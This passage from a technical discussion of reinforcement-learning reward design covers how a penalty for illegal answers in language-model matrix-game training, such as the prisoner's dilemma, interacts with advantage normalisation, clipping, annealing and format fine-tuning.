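|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise all eight together | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 |
| Normalise, then limit advantages to between −2 and 2 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2 |
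| Raise −100 to −1, then normalise | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| Normalise legal rewards separately and give illegal answers −2 | +0.87 | −1.15 | −2 |
| Divide by 5 and subtract the average of the other seven | +2.97 | +2.74 | −20.1 |

Clipping preserves the difference between the legal moves only if it comes before normalisation, because limiting the advantages afterwards can't restore that difference. But clipping the penalty beforehand is the same as choosing a mild penalty, so there would be little reason to set r_null at −100.

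**Normalising the legal rewards separately** is the most direct fix, because the penalty no longer affects how the legal moves compare. It also gives a group in which every answer is illegal a negative advantage instead of zero, although this still doesn't show the model which answer would be legal. It needs a rule for groups whose legal rewards are all equal, such as giving the legal answers an advantage of zero.

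Schmied and colleagues use a version of this method, normalising the environment's rewards before subtracting 5 for an invalid answer. In the group of eight, −5 on the normalised scale is about −1.9 in the original points. Even if the algorithm normalised the rewards again, the legal moves would still be 1.06 standard deviations apart. Their ablations cover other parts of the method, such as reasoning and listing the legal moves in the prompt, so their results don't show how much the separate normalisation contributes.

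Dividing by a constant, as Piche and colleagues do, also keeps the difference between the legal moves fixed. With their divisor of 5 and their baseline, the difference is 0.23 in a group of eight, whatever the penalty. But a penalty of −100 gives the illegal answer a huge negative advantage. Their optimiser, Adam, divides updates by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so one huge penalty could still make the following updates too small. They avoid this by using retries instead of a penalty.

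Adding a penalty to Advantage Alignment would also teach a model to punish its opponent for the model's own formatting mistakes, because the method encourages a model to withhold help from its opponent after rounds in which the model did badly. If the other games in the group earned 0.6 in a round, the scaled payoff for mutual cooperation, being exploited gives an advantage of −0.6 for that round. An illegal answer at −6, or −1.2 after scaling, gives −1.8, so the model would learn to punish its opponent three times as strongly for the formatting mistake as for being exploited.

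**Annealing the penalty** means changing it during training. A designer could start at −6, while the model is learning the format, and move to −1 once illegal answers are rare. Both values are below the maximin value in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so the equilibria stay the same. But this schedule applies the heavier penalty when illegal answers are common, which is when a penalty most hides the difference between legal moves. According to the variance formula, a designer who wants to keep the legal moves equally distinguishable should start with a lighter penalty and increase it as illegal answers become rarer. Cutting the illegal rate from 10% to 0.1% allows a gap between legal and illegal rewards about ten times as large, although by then there is much less need for a heavy penalty.

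Starting with a heavy penalty makes sense only if the designer is willing to delay learning about the game. Tennant and colleagues switched from game payoffs to moral rewards halfway through some runs, and their models adapted, so changing r_null partway through is probably feasible. A designer who does this should reset running reward statistics at the change, or the old penalties will keep scaling down the new rewards.

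**Training the format first** means the model doesn't have to learn it from the penalty during the game. The designer can fine-tune the model on examples of legal answers, then start reinforcement learning with a mild penalty for the few mistakes that remain. Garcia Segura and colleagues deliberately avoided this kind of fine-tuning and relied on written instructions. Schmied and colleagues found that fine-tuning on expert examples brought a small Gemma 2 model close to the expert's performance on bandit problems, so a model of this size can learn both a format and a way of choosing from supervised examples.

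That effectiveness is also a risk in a matrix game, because examples split evenly between cooperation and defection would teach the model to cooperate half the time, erasing its original tendencies. Rewarding every legal answer equally isn't neutral either, because it reinforces the more common move more strongly. A safer method is to collect many answers from the original model, discard the illegal ones and fine-tune on the rest. If the model originally cooperated in 70% of its legal answers, about 70% of the examples will show cooperation, and the model can learn the format without changing much about how it plays.
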